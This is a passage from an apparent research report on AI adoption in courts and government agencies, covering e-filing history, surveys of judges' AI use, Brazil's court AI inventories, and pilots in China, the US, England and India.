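| 2014 | – | 74% | 86% by mid-May |

The 2009 result comes from *Electronic Tax Filing in the United States* (Pippin and Tosun, 2014) and probably covers only part of the year. The 2014 result comes from *More businesses are electronically filing tax returns* (Don't Mess With Taxes, 2014). Even if we subtract three points from the 2014 result to account for late paper returns, the diffusion forecast for that year was about nine points too low.

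The straight line, the cruder method, came closer for 2011, but largely by luck. It was seven points too high in 2008 (about two without the stimulus returns) and about five too high in 2010. Then a law not factored into the forecast brought the actual rate back up to the line. Extended further, the line would have passed 100% in 2016.

The diffusion model's forecast was too low partly because it left out legislation, but it was already low in 2010, before the mandate took effect. The larger problem was that its projected gains shrank to one or two percentage points a year, as if electronic filing were going to level off not far above 74%. MITRE found this plausible because those most willing to switch had already done so, and 29% of American adults didn't use the internet, which limited how many could file their own returns online. But that limit was rising, and some of the recent slowdown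 was temporary, as the Oversight Board had suspected in early 2007 when it pointed to the end of TeleFile. The curve had the right general shape, but its last value was below the 98% of 2026 by almost a quarter of all returns.

Even with the mandate in place, officials expected 75% in 2011 and 77% in 2012, about three percentage points below the actual result each year.

### Services offered, used and processed

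Governments report digital progress in three ways: the share of services available online, the share of cases in which people use the online service, and the share of cases that the agency then settles without paper or staff. AI that decides cases would appear only in the third measure.

Germany's Online Access Act of 2017 gave federal, state and local authorities until the end of 2022 to offer their services online. Officials grouped the services into 575 bundles, but only about a hundred were available nationwide by the deadline. Others were available only in some towns. The Act mainly covered the citizen's side of the transaction, so an office could put a form online and still print the submissions it received.

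Denmark required businesses to accept official letters in a digital mailbox from November 2013. Residents aged 15 and over had to do the same from November 2014, unless they obtained an exemption, for instance because of a disability or because they had no computer at home. About nine in ten people were soon receiving their official post this way. American taxpayers took decades to reach a similar level of digital use, but the Danish level was easier to reach because a letter legally arrives when it reaches the mailbox, whether or not anyone opens it.

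Immigration applications are a purer example of agency adjudication, and the US government was slow even to offer electronic filing for them. Its immigration agency opened an electronic filing system in 2012, but four years later applicants could use it for only two of about ninety types of benefit. Those two types may have made up a very different share of cases.

People can take decades to start using a digital public service after it becomes available. Taxpayers across the United States could file electronically in 1990, but fewer than 4% of returns were filed that way. Adoption also varied between countries. In 2006, according to MITRE, 80% of returns were filed electronically in Australia, 55% in Canada and 36% in the United Kingdom.

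The gap can be as wide within one agency. In 2012, electronic filing passed 80% for individual returns, but employers filed only 27.7% of their employment tax returns electronically, although these forms are short and simple. The IRS Oversight Board offers a convincing reason. Refunds arrive sooner when returns are filed electronically, and about 80% of individual returns bring a refund, compared with fewer than a tenth of business and tax-exempt returns, so employers had much less to gain from speed. In June 2026, ETAAC was still urging the IRS to prioritize electronic filing of employment returns (*Annual Report to Congress*, 2026).

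For years, taxpayers who filed electronically also had to mail a signed form, so most of the 24.6 million electronic returns of 1998 still involved paper. The IRS began testing electronic signatures in 1999, but the whole process became paperless only in 2002, with the use of a personal identification number.

The remaining paper returns also limited what the IRS could do with the electronic ones. To save money, its staff typed in only some of the lines from paper returns. The agency wanted paper and electronic filers to face the same chance of an audit, so it loaded only those lines from electronic returns into its databases. Telephone numbers, for example, were not typed in, so an employee who needed one from a paper return had to fetch the original, according to GAO.

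The IRS automated decisions where the data were complete enough. In 2010 its error-checking software corrected 7.7 million returns that involved a single tax credit. The software applied rules to a question with one right answer, and about 60% of its corrections were in the taxpayer's favour.

By 2026 almost all US tax returns were filed electronically, but many were not processed automatically. The IRS had processed about 139 million individual returns by the end of the filing season, 98% of them electronic, and its filters had stopped more than 14 million for review. At least about 11 million of those were electronic, since only about 3 million returns were on paper. The National Taxpayer Advocate reports that more than a million people did not get their refunds within the normal processing time and waited about five and a half weeks on average. If the IRS held a return on suspicion of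 identity theft, the taxpayer had to prove who they were before it released the refund. The telephone line for verifying identity received about 2.4 million calls, and staff answered 19% of them.

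## Surveys and official inventories of AI use today

Courts and tax agencies could count electronic filings because every one passed through their computers. But a judge who asks a chatbot about a point of law may leave no record with the court, so much of the evidence on AI use comes from surveys. Most of the rest comes from inventories, in which an authority lists the AI projects that its courts or agencies report.

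### A random sample of US federal judges

Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and picked 502 at random, taking about 29% of each type. They emailed these judges a five-minute questionnaire on 2 December 2025, and 112 (22.3%) had replied when it closed on 19 December.

The questionnaire named twelve AI tools and asked judges how often they used each one in judicial work. The researchers classified each judge by the tool they used most often.

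| Use of AI in judicial work | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 6 | 5.4% |
| Weekly | 19 | 17.0% |
| Monthly | 22 | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 22 | 19.6% |
| Never | 43 | 38.4% |

Of the 112 respondents, 61.6% had used at least one of the tools, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The university's own news item, from Northwestern Engineering, was titled *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*. LawNext, a legal technology site, added in its headline that daily use remained rare. Both headlines describe the results fairly.

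Legal research was the most common use (30.0%), followed by reviewing documents (15.5%). Judges used the AI features of legal databases more than general chatbots. Two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and three used it to edit them. Eight used it to draft letters, emails, articles and the like.

Some judges gave contradictory answers about whether they used AI. In the question about tasks, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had just reported using one of the listed AI tools, three of them weekly. If all fifteen count as non-users, the share who had ever used AI falls from 62% to 48%, and the weekly share from 22% to 20%. The researchers had chosen not to define AI, and one judge asked whether text prediction counted. A judge who reads the AI answer at the top of a database search may not think of that as using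 AI.

One in three judges permitted or encouraged the people in their chambers to use AI, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories are imprecise. One judge who chose "formally prohibited" lets clerks use AI for legal research, and another who encourages AI forbids using it to write any part of an order. The 20.4% figure is therefore not the share of chambers that don't use AI.

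Judges reported more use of AI for research by their staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and they may not know about all of their staff's use. A judge who never uses AI may still read memos that a clerk prepared with it.

### What the silent judges could change

With 112 replies, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way for a figure near 50%. For weekly use, the same formula gives a range of roughly 15% to 30%. These margins cover only random sampling error, not the possibility that the 390 judges who didn't reply differ from those who did.

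A simple formula shows how much they could matter. Let r be the share of respondents who use AI, and let f be how likely a silent judge is to use it compared with a respondent. The share in the whole sample is then

r × (0.223 + 0.777f)

because 22.3% of the sample replied and 77.7% did not. If f is 1, the survey figure is right. The table shows two other cases, chosen only for illustration.

| | Among respondents | If silent judges are half as likely to use AI | If silent judges are 1.5 times as likely |
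|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used AI in judicial work | 61.6% | 38% | 86% |
| Use it weekly or daily | 22.4% | 14% | 31% |
| Use it for legal research | 30.0% | 18% | 42% |
| Never used it | 38.4% | 62% | 14% |

The finding that most federal judges have used AI would be wrong if judges who didn't reply to the survey were about a quarter less likely to have used it than those who did. The finding that only a minority use it every week is much more robust, since nonrespondents would have to be 2.6 times as likely as respondents to do so before weekly users became a majority. Almost certainly, fewer than half of federal judges were using AI every week in December 2025. The survey didn't cover state courts, where most American judges sit.

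Non-response could bias the figures on chambers policy in a different way. If judges interested in AI were more likely to reply, the share permitting it is too high and the share prohibiting it too low. If judges with strong views of either kind were more likely to reply, both shares are too high and the share with no policy is too low. Legal research would probably still rank first in either case, because non-response would change the order only if it varied by task.

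It is hard to tell whether the survey overstates or understates AI use. Interest in the subject would make judges who use AI more likely to respond, but they also had reason to keep quiet, because judges had recently been in the news for opinions containing AI errors. One respondent said they would seriously consider resigning if they published an opinion with invented citations. Some non-users also made an effort to be counted. Four of the 112 replies were emails from judges who said they didn't use AI and answered no other questions.

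The mix of judges who replied has little effect on the overall estimate of weekly or daily AI use. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate (33.7%) and were the most likely to report using AI weekly or daily, at 32%, compared with 22% of magistrate judges and 14% of district judges. Reweighting the answers to match the actual mix of judges still gives about 22% overall, although that calculation relies on only six appeals judges, two of whom used AI weekly.

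### State courts in 2025 and 2026

Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations and Technology* (2025), the main survey of state courts, covers respondents' courts as well as the respondents themselves. The institute produced it with help from the National Center for State Courts and surveyed 443 judges and court staff in March and April 2025. Of these, 17% said their court had generative AI and another 17% expected it within a year, compared with 85% who said their court had e-filing. About 70% said their court did not allow staff to use AI for court business, and 75% said it had provided no AI training.

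These are shares of respondents, several of whom may work in the same court. Their courts had a mean of 109 judges but a median of 17, so some answers came from very large courts. The institute belongs to Thomson Reuters, which sells AI research tools to lawyers and judges, and its report urges courts to plan for generative AI. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the recommendations, though a seller would gain little from a figure as low as 17%.

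If all the plans reported in the earlier survey had worked out, about a third of respondents would have had generative AI in their courts by spring 2026. The repeat survey, Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), came out in August. Just over 10% of respondents said their court had integrated AI tools into its operations or workflows, 17% said it planned to within a year, and more than 70% said neither was true.

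This doesn't mean that courts gave up AI, because "integrated into operations or workflows" is a stricter test than having generative AI, and the number of respondents fell from 443 to 116. But the repeat survey shows no sign of the expected doubling, and the share of courts about to start is still 17%. Courts' stated plans were poor evidence of what they would do in the e-filing surveys of 2009, and they look like poor evidence here too.

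Courts did become better prepared for AI. The share of respondents whose court offered AI training rose from 25% to 39%, and about half now had an AI policy, a set of principles or a governance committee at their court.

Individual use was far more common than this. An overwhelming majority of the 2026 respondents already used AI in their work, mostly through public services such as ChatGPT. About half of the judges and law clerks used it for legal research. Drafting and editing were the most common uses overall, although hardly any federal judges had reported drafting court documents with AI eight months earlier. The two results are compatible because the state respondents include clerks and administrators, who may be drafting emails rather than court documents. Only 2% used AI for scheduling, although many respondents described scheduling as laborious. An individual can paste a letter into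 a chatbot, but scheduling hearings usually requires access to the court's calendar.

### Why judges can be ahead of their courts

Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in law, medicine, journalism and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, mainly to learn why professionals decline tools that their employers provide. In American courts, the more common problem seems to be people using tools that the court hasn't provided.

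A judge can start using AI through a web browser or a new feature in a legal database that the court already pays for. To adopt AI officially, the court has to write a policy, check security, find money, run a procurement, connect the tool to the case files and train staff. Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, reviewed 43 studies of public bodies and found obstacles at most of these steps, including outdated systems, data held in separate silos and fragmented procurement. These obstacles don't prevent individual officials from using AI on their phones.

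One federal respondent wrote that the judiciary's approved AI tools were "basically nil" and reported using a legal database's AI tools instead. Another wanted to use the same tools but wasn't yet allowed to. Rules vary because, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026), each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, whereas a central office directed the move to electronic filing. The National Center for State Courts knows of no state that requires its judges to be trained in using AI.

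Suppose each judge in a court of 17 has a 22% chance of using AI weekly, independently of the others. The chance that none of them uses it weekly is 0.78 to the power of 17, or about 1.5%. The court could therefore truthfully report that it has no AI even though at least one of its judges almost certainly uses it.

Courts can also acquire AI without deciding to. Warren (2025), in *Courts remain slow to AI adoption*, points out that most case management, document management and e-filing systems already use some AI to sort documents, and that vendors are quickly adding features that summarise cases or build timelines. More than 80% of the 2025 respondents worked in courts with such systems, and 70% worked in courts that didn't allow AI for court business, which means many must have been in both groups. A ban of this kind is mainly evidence of official policy, and it gives staff a reason to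 under-report their own use.

### Brazil, where the institutions moved too

Brazil has both kinds of evidence for the same judiciary. Justen's *Uso de IA pelos Tribunais e Juizes Brasileiros* (2026) reports that about half of the judges and staff surveyed in 2024 by CNJ, the council that oversees the courts, had used generative AI. CNJ data published in December 2026 point to a steep rise in use by judges since then. Motta's *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (2026) reports from the same data that only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose their AI use, so a search of published judgments for disclosures would miss nearly all of it.

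Official adoption of AI is much further along in Brazil's judiciary than in American state courts. A 2025 survey of Brazilian public bodies found that 94% of those in the judiciary used AI, compared with 59% of federal and state bodies as a whole and 27% of city governments (Camargo 2026, *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*). Gontijo (2026), in *Uso de Inteligência Artificial avança e já alcança quase 60% dos órgãos*, describes AI as part of the federal and state bodies' routine, but a body can count as a user if it has just one system in one department.

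CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) lists 157 projects in 43 courts. A companion document, CNJ's *Relatório de IA no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), refers to data from 51 courts. If those 51 courts are the ones that answered, about 84% of them had at least one project.

| Stage of the project | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
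| In regular use | 92 | 58.6% |
| Testing or pilot | 38 | 24.2% |
| In development | 23 | 14.6% |
| Being planned | 3 | 1.9% |
| Discontinued | 1 | 0.6% |

Courts began 13 of these projects in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 67 in 2025. A growth curve fitted to these numbers would probably overstate growth, because the inventory lists what existed in 2025. A project that a court started in 2020 and dropped in 2022, for example, is probably missing, so the early years look emptier than they were. The only discontinued project on the list wasn't really a failure, because the court in Rio de Janeiro merged it into a larger one.

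Courts could name up to five tasks for each project. The most common task was summarising documents (69 projects), followed by classifying documents or cases (59) and generating text such as drafts, orders and judgments (56). CNJ doesn't break down the projects' stages by task, but if text-generation projects were in regular use at the same rate as the others, about 33 of the 56 would be in regular use.

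A project counts as in "regular use" regardless of how many people use it or how much work it does. A tool that three clerks open each morning counts the same as one that drafts a thousand orders a day. The courts themselves often lack data on the extent of use, since 48 projects had no formal performance indicators and only 32 had indicators that someone monitored regularly. Only 13 had public reports on how well they worked.

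Brazil shows that institutions can adopt AI without trailing far behind individuals. Its courts built 99 of the 157 projects without outside partners, so many could avoid a long procurement process. Almost all their new cases were already electronic, so the software could read them. The council also runs a platform where courts can share AI models, although only 51 projects were registered there. Courts most often named technical limits and poor data as obstacles, with 60 mentions each, while lack of money was mentioned only 33 times. But every answer came from a court that had started a project, so the ranking may not reflect the obstacles at courts that never did.

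### Which levels of use these figures can show

A figure for "AI use" is more useful to forecasters if it separates transcribing hearings from deciding cases. The table compares the main figures against the five levels of use.

| Source | Clerical use | Research and summary | Drafting | Reviewed decision | Unreviewed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaitley and colleagues, federal judges | yes | yes | yes | hints only | no |
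| Thomson Reuters Institute, whether a court has generative AI, 2025 | not separated | not separated | not separated | no | no |
| Thomson Reuters Institute, individuals' tasks, 2026 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CNJ, inventory of projects | yes | yes | yes | mixed with drafting | no |
| Camargo, public bodies with AI | not separated | not separated | not separated | no | no |

In the federal survey, five of 110 judges selected "inform decisions" from a list of tasks they used AI for, and two selected "make decisions". The questionnaire didn't define either phrase, so "make decisions" could mean anything from setting a hearing date to deciding who wins the case.

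The Brazilian inventory doesn't show whether judges decide before or after they see the generated text, so its 56 text-generating projects could involve drafting, reviewed decisions or both. The same software can be used for either, so distinguishing them would require a record of when the judge reached a view.

Questionnaires for judges can't detect the top level of AI use, where decisions are issued without review, because no judge handled those decisions and could report them. Evidence of such decisions would have to come from the records of the court or agency that issued them, such as system logs showing that no official opened the file.

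## Reported pilots and routine use in courts

Placing a court's AI tool on the five levels of use requires knowing what the tool does with a case and what the judge does next. Surveys rarely record this, so the information comes from descriptions of particular tools, mostly by courts, vendors, journalists and legal scholars.

### Brazil

Rio de Janeiro's state court has a generative AI assistant called ASSIS in its case management system. When a judge asks for a summary or a draft decision, ASSIS writes one from the case file and earlier rulings, and the judge reviews it. Ferrari and colleagues describe this tool and several others. Their account is partly an insider's, because Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the national rules on AI in courts.

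| Tool | Court | Start | What it does | Level of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VICTOR | Supreme Federal Court | 2019 | flags appeals that may raise one of 28 known constitutional themes | research and summary |
| Athos | Superior Court of Justice | by 2020 | groups appeals that raise the same legal question | research and summary |
| ASSIS | Rio de Janeiro state court | by 2024 | drafts decisions and summaries | drafting |
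| MARIA | Supreme Federal Court | December 2024 | drafts summaries and headnotes of opinions | drafting |
| Logos | Superior Court of Justice | February 2025 | drafts rulings and assessments of cases | drafting |
| Chat-JT | labour courts | by May 2025 | helps judges write rulings in line with precedent | drafting |

A person makes the final decision in all of these systems. VICTOR, for example, could return "inconclusive", and a civil servant made the final classification regardless of its output. Judges could also use the drafting tools for reviewed decisions, by asking for a draft before forming a view of the case. National rules forbid judges from asking AI what the outcome should be, but asking for a draft without specifying an outcome is close to doing that.

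Only Athos has a published usage figure. In 2020 and 2021, the Superior Court of Justice used Athos for 40% of the recurring legal questions that the court newly selected for a single precedent-setting decision, which makes its use routine. The other tools are official rather than pilots, but nobody has published how many rulings begin as their drafts.

CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reports that 33 of the 51 courts that answered a November 2025 survey had AI in operation, and three more were only testing it. Some of this official adoption closely resembles private use, since 12 of the 51 courts said they relied on personal accounts to license their AI, half of them free. Only 16 of the 51 automatically logged the use of generative AI in judicial decisions. Such logs would be needed to establish whether AI writes half of a country's judgments.

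Ferrari and colleagues attribute much of Brazil's progress to CODEX, a national data store that CNJ built with the state court of Rondônia. Brazilian courts had bought or written many separate case management systems that couldn't easily exchange files. CODEX copies documents and case data from these systems into one place and holds more than 337 million proceedings. Developers can train and test models on this data without negotiating with each court.

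The inventory of projects doesn't support giving CODEX that much credit, since only 29 of the 157 projects CNJ listed in 2025 used it as a data source. About 90% of the courts surveyed used their own data. Most of the tools needed electronic case files in the court's own system, which nearly every Brazilian court already had. A national data store probably matters more for tools that several courts share, but those are still a minority.

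The number of projects has grown from 14 in a 2019 handbook to 157 in November 2025. *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário brasileiro*, from the Brazilian law school IDP, analyses 140 projects in CNJ's 2023 survey. The total rose by only 17 over the next two years. Just 29 of the 157 date from 2023 or earlier, so at least 111 of the 140 projects counted in 2023 were no longer on the November 2025 list.

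Not all of the missing projects failed. The 2025 inventory covers state, federal and labour courts, so it leaves out the tools of the two highest courts. Some courts may have listed only recent work, or merged an old project into a new one and given the new start date. Generative AI also made many older classifiers look obsolete, and replacing one doesn't mean a court is giving up on AI. But even if these explanations account for half of the missing projects, dozens of others disappeared within about two years, while the inventory records only one discontinued project.

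### China

China's courts began publishing their judgments on a central website in 2014, on the orders of the Supreme People's Court. The site now holds more than 160 million documents. In 2016 the court launched a "smart courts" programme that covers everything from online filing to AI. Much of the programme does not involve AI judges. The Internet Courts in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, for instance, let people file, mediate and argue online disputes from a phone, and foreign writers easily confuse an online court with an automated one.

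The Same Type Case Reference system, introduced in 2015, is the most important of the AI tools for deciding cases. A judge uploads a complaint or the record of a hearing. One program searches for similar past cases, another analyses how courts decided them, and a third drafts a judgment. The system can also suggest an outcome or calculate an expected sentence. Versions differ between provinces, but at least where a province has installed all three programs and judges rely on them, the system is in reviewed-decision use, because its suggestion comes before the judge's decision.

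Shanghai's System 206, in development since 2017, helps with criminal cases. The technology company iFlytek built it with the city's courts, prosecutors and police. It checks evidence, displays documents on courtroom screens when someone asks for them aloud, and transcribes the hearing, identifying each speaker. A Shanghai court used it in a trial in January 2019. Later studies cited by Ferrari and colleagues found that benefits were uneven and that use was concentrated in simple, high-volume cases.

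China's national model, FaXin, dates from November 2024 and has a database of 320 million entries, including judgments, legal documents and articles. Its official purposes include speeding up judicial paperwork, and members of the public can ask it for legal advice. According to one unpublished study, FaXin also alerts a supervisor when a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, and the record counts in the judge's performance review. If that is accurate, judges still check every case but have a career reason to agree with FaXin.

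The boldest claim is about Xiao Zhi 3.0, used in Hangzhou since 2019. It began with simple financial cases and now summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. Press reports describe one case that it helped complete in under 30 minutes, and a law review article calls it a "robojudge" that can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. The speed does not show who decided the case, and a human judge may well have approved the result. Ferrari and colleagues write that it is unclear how much AI assists Chinese court decisions overall, or whether litigants can refuse it. They also conclude that China's systems still require human oversight for critical decisions, which fits poorly with the robojudge claim.

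These accounts are hard to check. Ferrari and colleagues had first-hand knowledge of Brazil, but for China they relied on public documents and secondary literature. The official figures mostly count what is in a database, not how many cases a tool was used in. Courts also don't publish all their judgments, so outside researchers can't estimate AI's share from a sample. China is probably ahead of other countries in how much AI use its courts officially encourage, but it is unknown how many of its judgments AI influences.

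### The United States

American courts have used some AI routinely for years, mostly for clerical work. In Palm Beach County, Florida, software has helped with docketing since 2016. It reads each filed document, extracts the relevant data, fills in the docket sheet and passes it to the case management system. Courts in Texas and California have installed similar systems. Many courts also have chatbots. Miami's SANDI, launched in 2022, answers questions about family court procedure and directs people to the right forms.

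Risk assessment is an older and more contested routine use. These tools use facts about a defendant to estimate the chance that he will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Courts in all but four states have used them before trial. The judge still decides on bail or the sentence. Many of the tools are simple scoring formulas, and only those whose weights came from past data count as AI. A score alone serves as research for the judge, but a tool that also recommends release is proposing an outcome.

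Generative AI built for judges is much newer. The National Center for State Courts reports that more than 50 courts are testing AI for research, document review or case management. The United States has roughly 15,000 to 17,000 state and municipal courts, so about 0.3% of them are testing it, although some of those are very large.

Los Angeles County Superior Court, one of the largest courts in the United States, began testing an AI tool from the company Learned Hand in February 2026, under a contract worth roughly $314,000. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) describes the project using interviews and public records. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the court's executive officer, six civil judges and their research attorneys use it to do research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. These are provisional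 decisions that a California court can give the parties before a hearing.

Riverside County's test is smaller, with a $10,000 agreement and seven civil and probate attorneys. The attorneys use the tool mainly for research memos, which judges read before deciding. The court's chief executive said the court wasn't using it for tentative rulings and described the exercise as "kicking the tires". Riverside is therefore at the research and summary level, while Los Angeles is at drafting or possibly reviewed decision.

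It isn't clear whether the tests involve real litigants. A Los Angeles spokesperson said the court tests the tool on motions it has already decided, outside live cases, and is months or years from putting it into service. The contract, however, permits live testing. Both courts refused to say whether plaintiffs know about the tests. Their policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so they appear not to require it for a draft that a judge has edited.

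The contract also includes a plan to test the tool in criminal, family and probate cases, and allows its use on motions to suppress evidence and requests for relief after a conviction. According to a judge who attended, two senior colleagues said at a lunch meeting that the tool might one day produce tentative decisions on petitions claiming racial bias in a conviction. The judge objected that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". The company and the court's executive officer deny any such plan, though the court confirms that the contract would permit it.

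The emails from Riverside suggest why such expansion is tempting. When asked which criminal work the tool should handle, the court pointed to the cases with the largest paper records, such as death penalty petitions and parole revocations. AI saves the most reading in cases with long files, and in criminal law those are often the cases where people have the most at stake. A court that cautiously starts with minor civil motions may therefore face pressure to move to serious cases sooner than that start suggests.

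Individual judges have also experimented publicly with language models. In 2024, Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked them whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". In a later case, he asked three models about the phrase "physically restrained", ten times each. He treated the answers as one more aid to finding ordinary meaning, like a dictionary. Only one judge was using the models this way, for research, and no court has adopted the practice as a procedure.

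Ho and Martin propose a different kind of pilot for the federal courts in *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026). They argue that judges now have three poor options: avoiding the best models, using them through personal accounts, or relying on the AI in legal databases, which they consider much weaker. Under their proposal, the judiciary would run its own secure testing environment. A judge could put the same question to several companies' models, inspect the sources and intermediate steps, and compare the answers with known outcomes. At first, the models would have access only to public records. The system would record which model version gave each answer, because an update can change the results.

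Stanford University, where both of them work, runs such a system for nearly 40,000 people with one or two full-time engineers, some part-time help and tens of thousands of dollars a month in model costs. Courts would probably pay more because they need stricter security. State courts already have a smaller version, an "AI Sandbox" run by the National Center for State Courts. The federal proposal dates from August 2026 and has not been carried out.

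South Korea's Supreme Court is developing its own language model for sentencing, trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts have the staff to do the same.

### England and Wales

On 9 June 2026 the government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious criminal cases. They are meant to research the law, analyse case material and summarise documents. The press release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims* (2026), describes tools "to be developed and tested", with trials in controlled environments before any use in court. New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) has "roll-out" in its headline but explains that the technology doesn't exist yet. Counting the announcement as a 2026 pilot would therefore date the pilot too early.

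The same announcement covered two simpler tools. Judges plan to use one to find cases that are ready for trial and to group similar hearings. The other transcribes judges' case notes, and immigration tribunals are already trying it. The transcription tool has a better chance than most of becoming routine, because the probation service has given a similar one to every probation officer in England and Wales.

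Judges in England and Wales have a general-purpose AI assistant that never went through a publicised pilot. Rozenberg's *Judging AI*, an account of an April 2026 lecture by Sir Colin Birss, the senior judge in charge of the business courts, reports that all of them have access to a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot. After finishing a judgment, Birss asks Copilot to look for internal inconsistencies and accepts or rejects what it finds. Other judges have it suggest deletions that would make a judgment anonymous. New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports that they first write the judgment in the normal way.

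This is a cautious use of AI in drafting, because the judge makes the decision and writes the text before the AI processes it. Judges' access to an AI tool is also weak evidence of how much they use it. A part-time judge wrote to Rozenberg that the secure Copilot was "not very adept" and worse than commercial models at finding legal sources.

Official statements don't quite agree on AI's future role in judicial decisions. According to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants* (2026), the Ministry of Justice stressed in June that AI would play no role in judicial decision-making. Days earlier, O'Reilly (2026), in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services*, had written for the courts service that AI might in future assist with some aspects of judicial decision-making, though never replace the judge in final determinations. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's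 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from October 2026, likewise says AI will "support but not replace" decisions. The courts service's wording leaves room for AI-assisted decisions that a judge reviews, while the ministry's does not.

### India

*AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (IANS, 2026) reports that India was piloting two national court tools on 31 July 2026, when a minister described them in a written reply to parliament. The Legal Research Analysis Assistant helps judges with legal research. Digital Courts 2.1 is a case management platform that lets judges dictate orders and judgments, transcribes the speech, and translates the text. The dictation feature is a clerical use because the judge composes every word of the original.

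The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, developed both. The current phase of India's court computerisation programme sets aside 53.57 crore rupees (about 536 million) for future technology, including AI. The reply, as reported, did not include start dates or the number of judges or courts taking part. The Supreme Court and each High Court set their own policies on AI, so even a successful pilot would need many separate decisions before it covered the country.

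### Robot judges, payment orders and AI arbitrators

The best-known report of a court at the highest level of use was false. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked for a "robot judge" to decide contract claims of under €7,000. The parties would upload their documents, the AI would rule, and either side could appeal to a human judge. The story spread widely through newspapers and academic articles. In February 2022 the ministry denied that it had ever had such a project or ambition, and said it was looking only at automating procedural steps. A forecaster who believed the 2019 report would have dated the first AI judge in a European court to around 2020.

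Automated payment orders do exist, and they may be one reason the robot judge sounded plausible. Germany has used them for decades. A creditor fills in a standard form claiming a sum of money. Software checks that the form is complete and produces an order to pay, and court staff step in if something is wrong with the application. The order includes a warning to the debtor that the court hasn't examined whether the claim is justified. If the debtor objects, the case can go to a judge; otherwise, the creditor can obtain an enforceable order.

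Payment order software follows fixed rules, so it isn't AI. It can take a case from claim to enforcement without anyone weighing the evidence, but it has no contested question to decide. Payment orders show that a legal system will accept automation where silence counts as agreement and an objection brings in a human. Such procedures are a promising place for AI to enter, for example by spotting obviously inflated claims.

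Private arbitration, in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court decide their case, has gone further with contested disputes. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued on documents alone, and both sides must agree to use it. The AI analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. This fully qualifies as a reviewed decision, but it doesn't count towards any of the four milestones, because an arbitrator is neither a court nor an agency, and the parties' consent removes many of the legal objections that a court would face.

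| Tool | Highest level reported | Human step that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian drafting assistants | drafting, possibly reviewed decision | judge reviews the draft and is responsible for the reasoning |
| China's similar-case system and FaXin | reviewed decision | judge decides, reportedly under pressure to agree |
| Xiao Zhi 3.0, Hangzhou | unreviewed decision, unconfirmed | unclear |
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | drafting, possibly reviewed decision | judge or research attorney checks the draft |
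| Copilot, England and Wales | drafting | judge writes first, then accepts or rejects changes |
| Digital Courts 2.1, India | clerical use | judge dictates the text |
| German payment orders (rule-based) | unreviewed decision, uncontested claims | a judge can hear the case if the debtor objects |
| American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator | reviewed decision | human arbitrator finalises the award |

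None of these courts is known to let AI issue judgments in contested cases without a human check, though there is a doubtful claim that Hangzhou does.

### How many pilots become routine

Courts announce launches because a launch is good news, and a vendor usually helps to publicise it. When a tool falls out of use, there is often no decision to announce, because staff stop opening it or a contract runs out. Even a reporting duty may not do much to reveal abandoned tools. *Pesquisa uso da inteligência artificial (IA) no Poder Judiciário* (Souza, Placca and colleagues, 2024) lists the research, development, deployment and use of AI among the things Brazilian courts must report to the national council, but does not list the ending of a project.

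Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2025) describes several tools that American police forces publicly dropped. Los Angeles police shut down a programme for identifying "chronic offenders" after an audit found that almost half of the people on it had been arrested for violent crime once or never. Chicago's police dropped a model that predicted who would be involved in a shooting, partly because its scores were unreliable. Court tools have had far less auditing of this kind, so the lack of reported closures is weak evidence that they work. Ferrari and colleagues do mention that courts have increasingly abandoned an earlier type of software, which built draft decisions from past rulings, but they don't name the courts.

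Only Brazil has enough data to estimate how many pilots succeed. In its 2025 inventory, 92 of the 131 projects that had reached testing, or 70%, were in regular use. This overstates the success rate because the total excludes projects that vanished earlier, although some of the 38 still in testing will also succeed.

The figure is much lower when counted from the 2023 survey. At most 29 of its 140 projects were still listed two years later, so even if all 29 were in regular use, only 21% had become routine as the same project. That is probably too low for pilots, because the 140 likely included projects that never reached testing, and some others continued inside a newer tool. The true share is probably between a fifth and 70%, a range too wide to treat any single pilot as a likely success.

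Brazil is also a favourable case, with electronic files everywhere and a central council that promotes AI. Elsewhere, the two Californian tests, India's two tools and the transcription trial in the English tribunals were still pilots when last reported. The Californian tests had run for only about three months by then, so they had not yet had time to succeed or fail.

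## Reported pilots and routine use in government agencies

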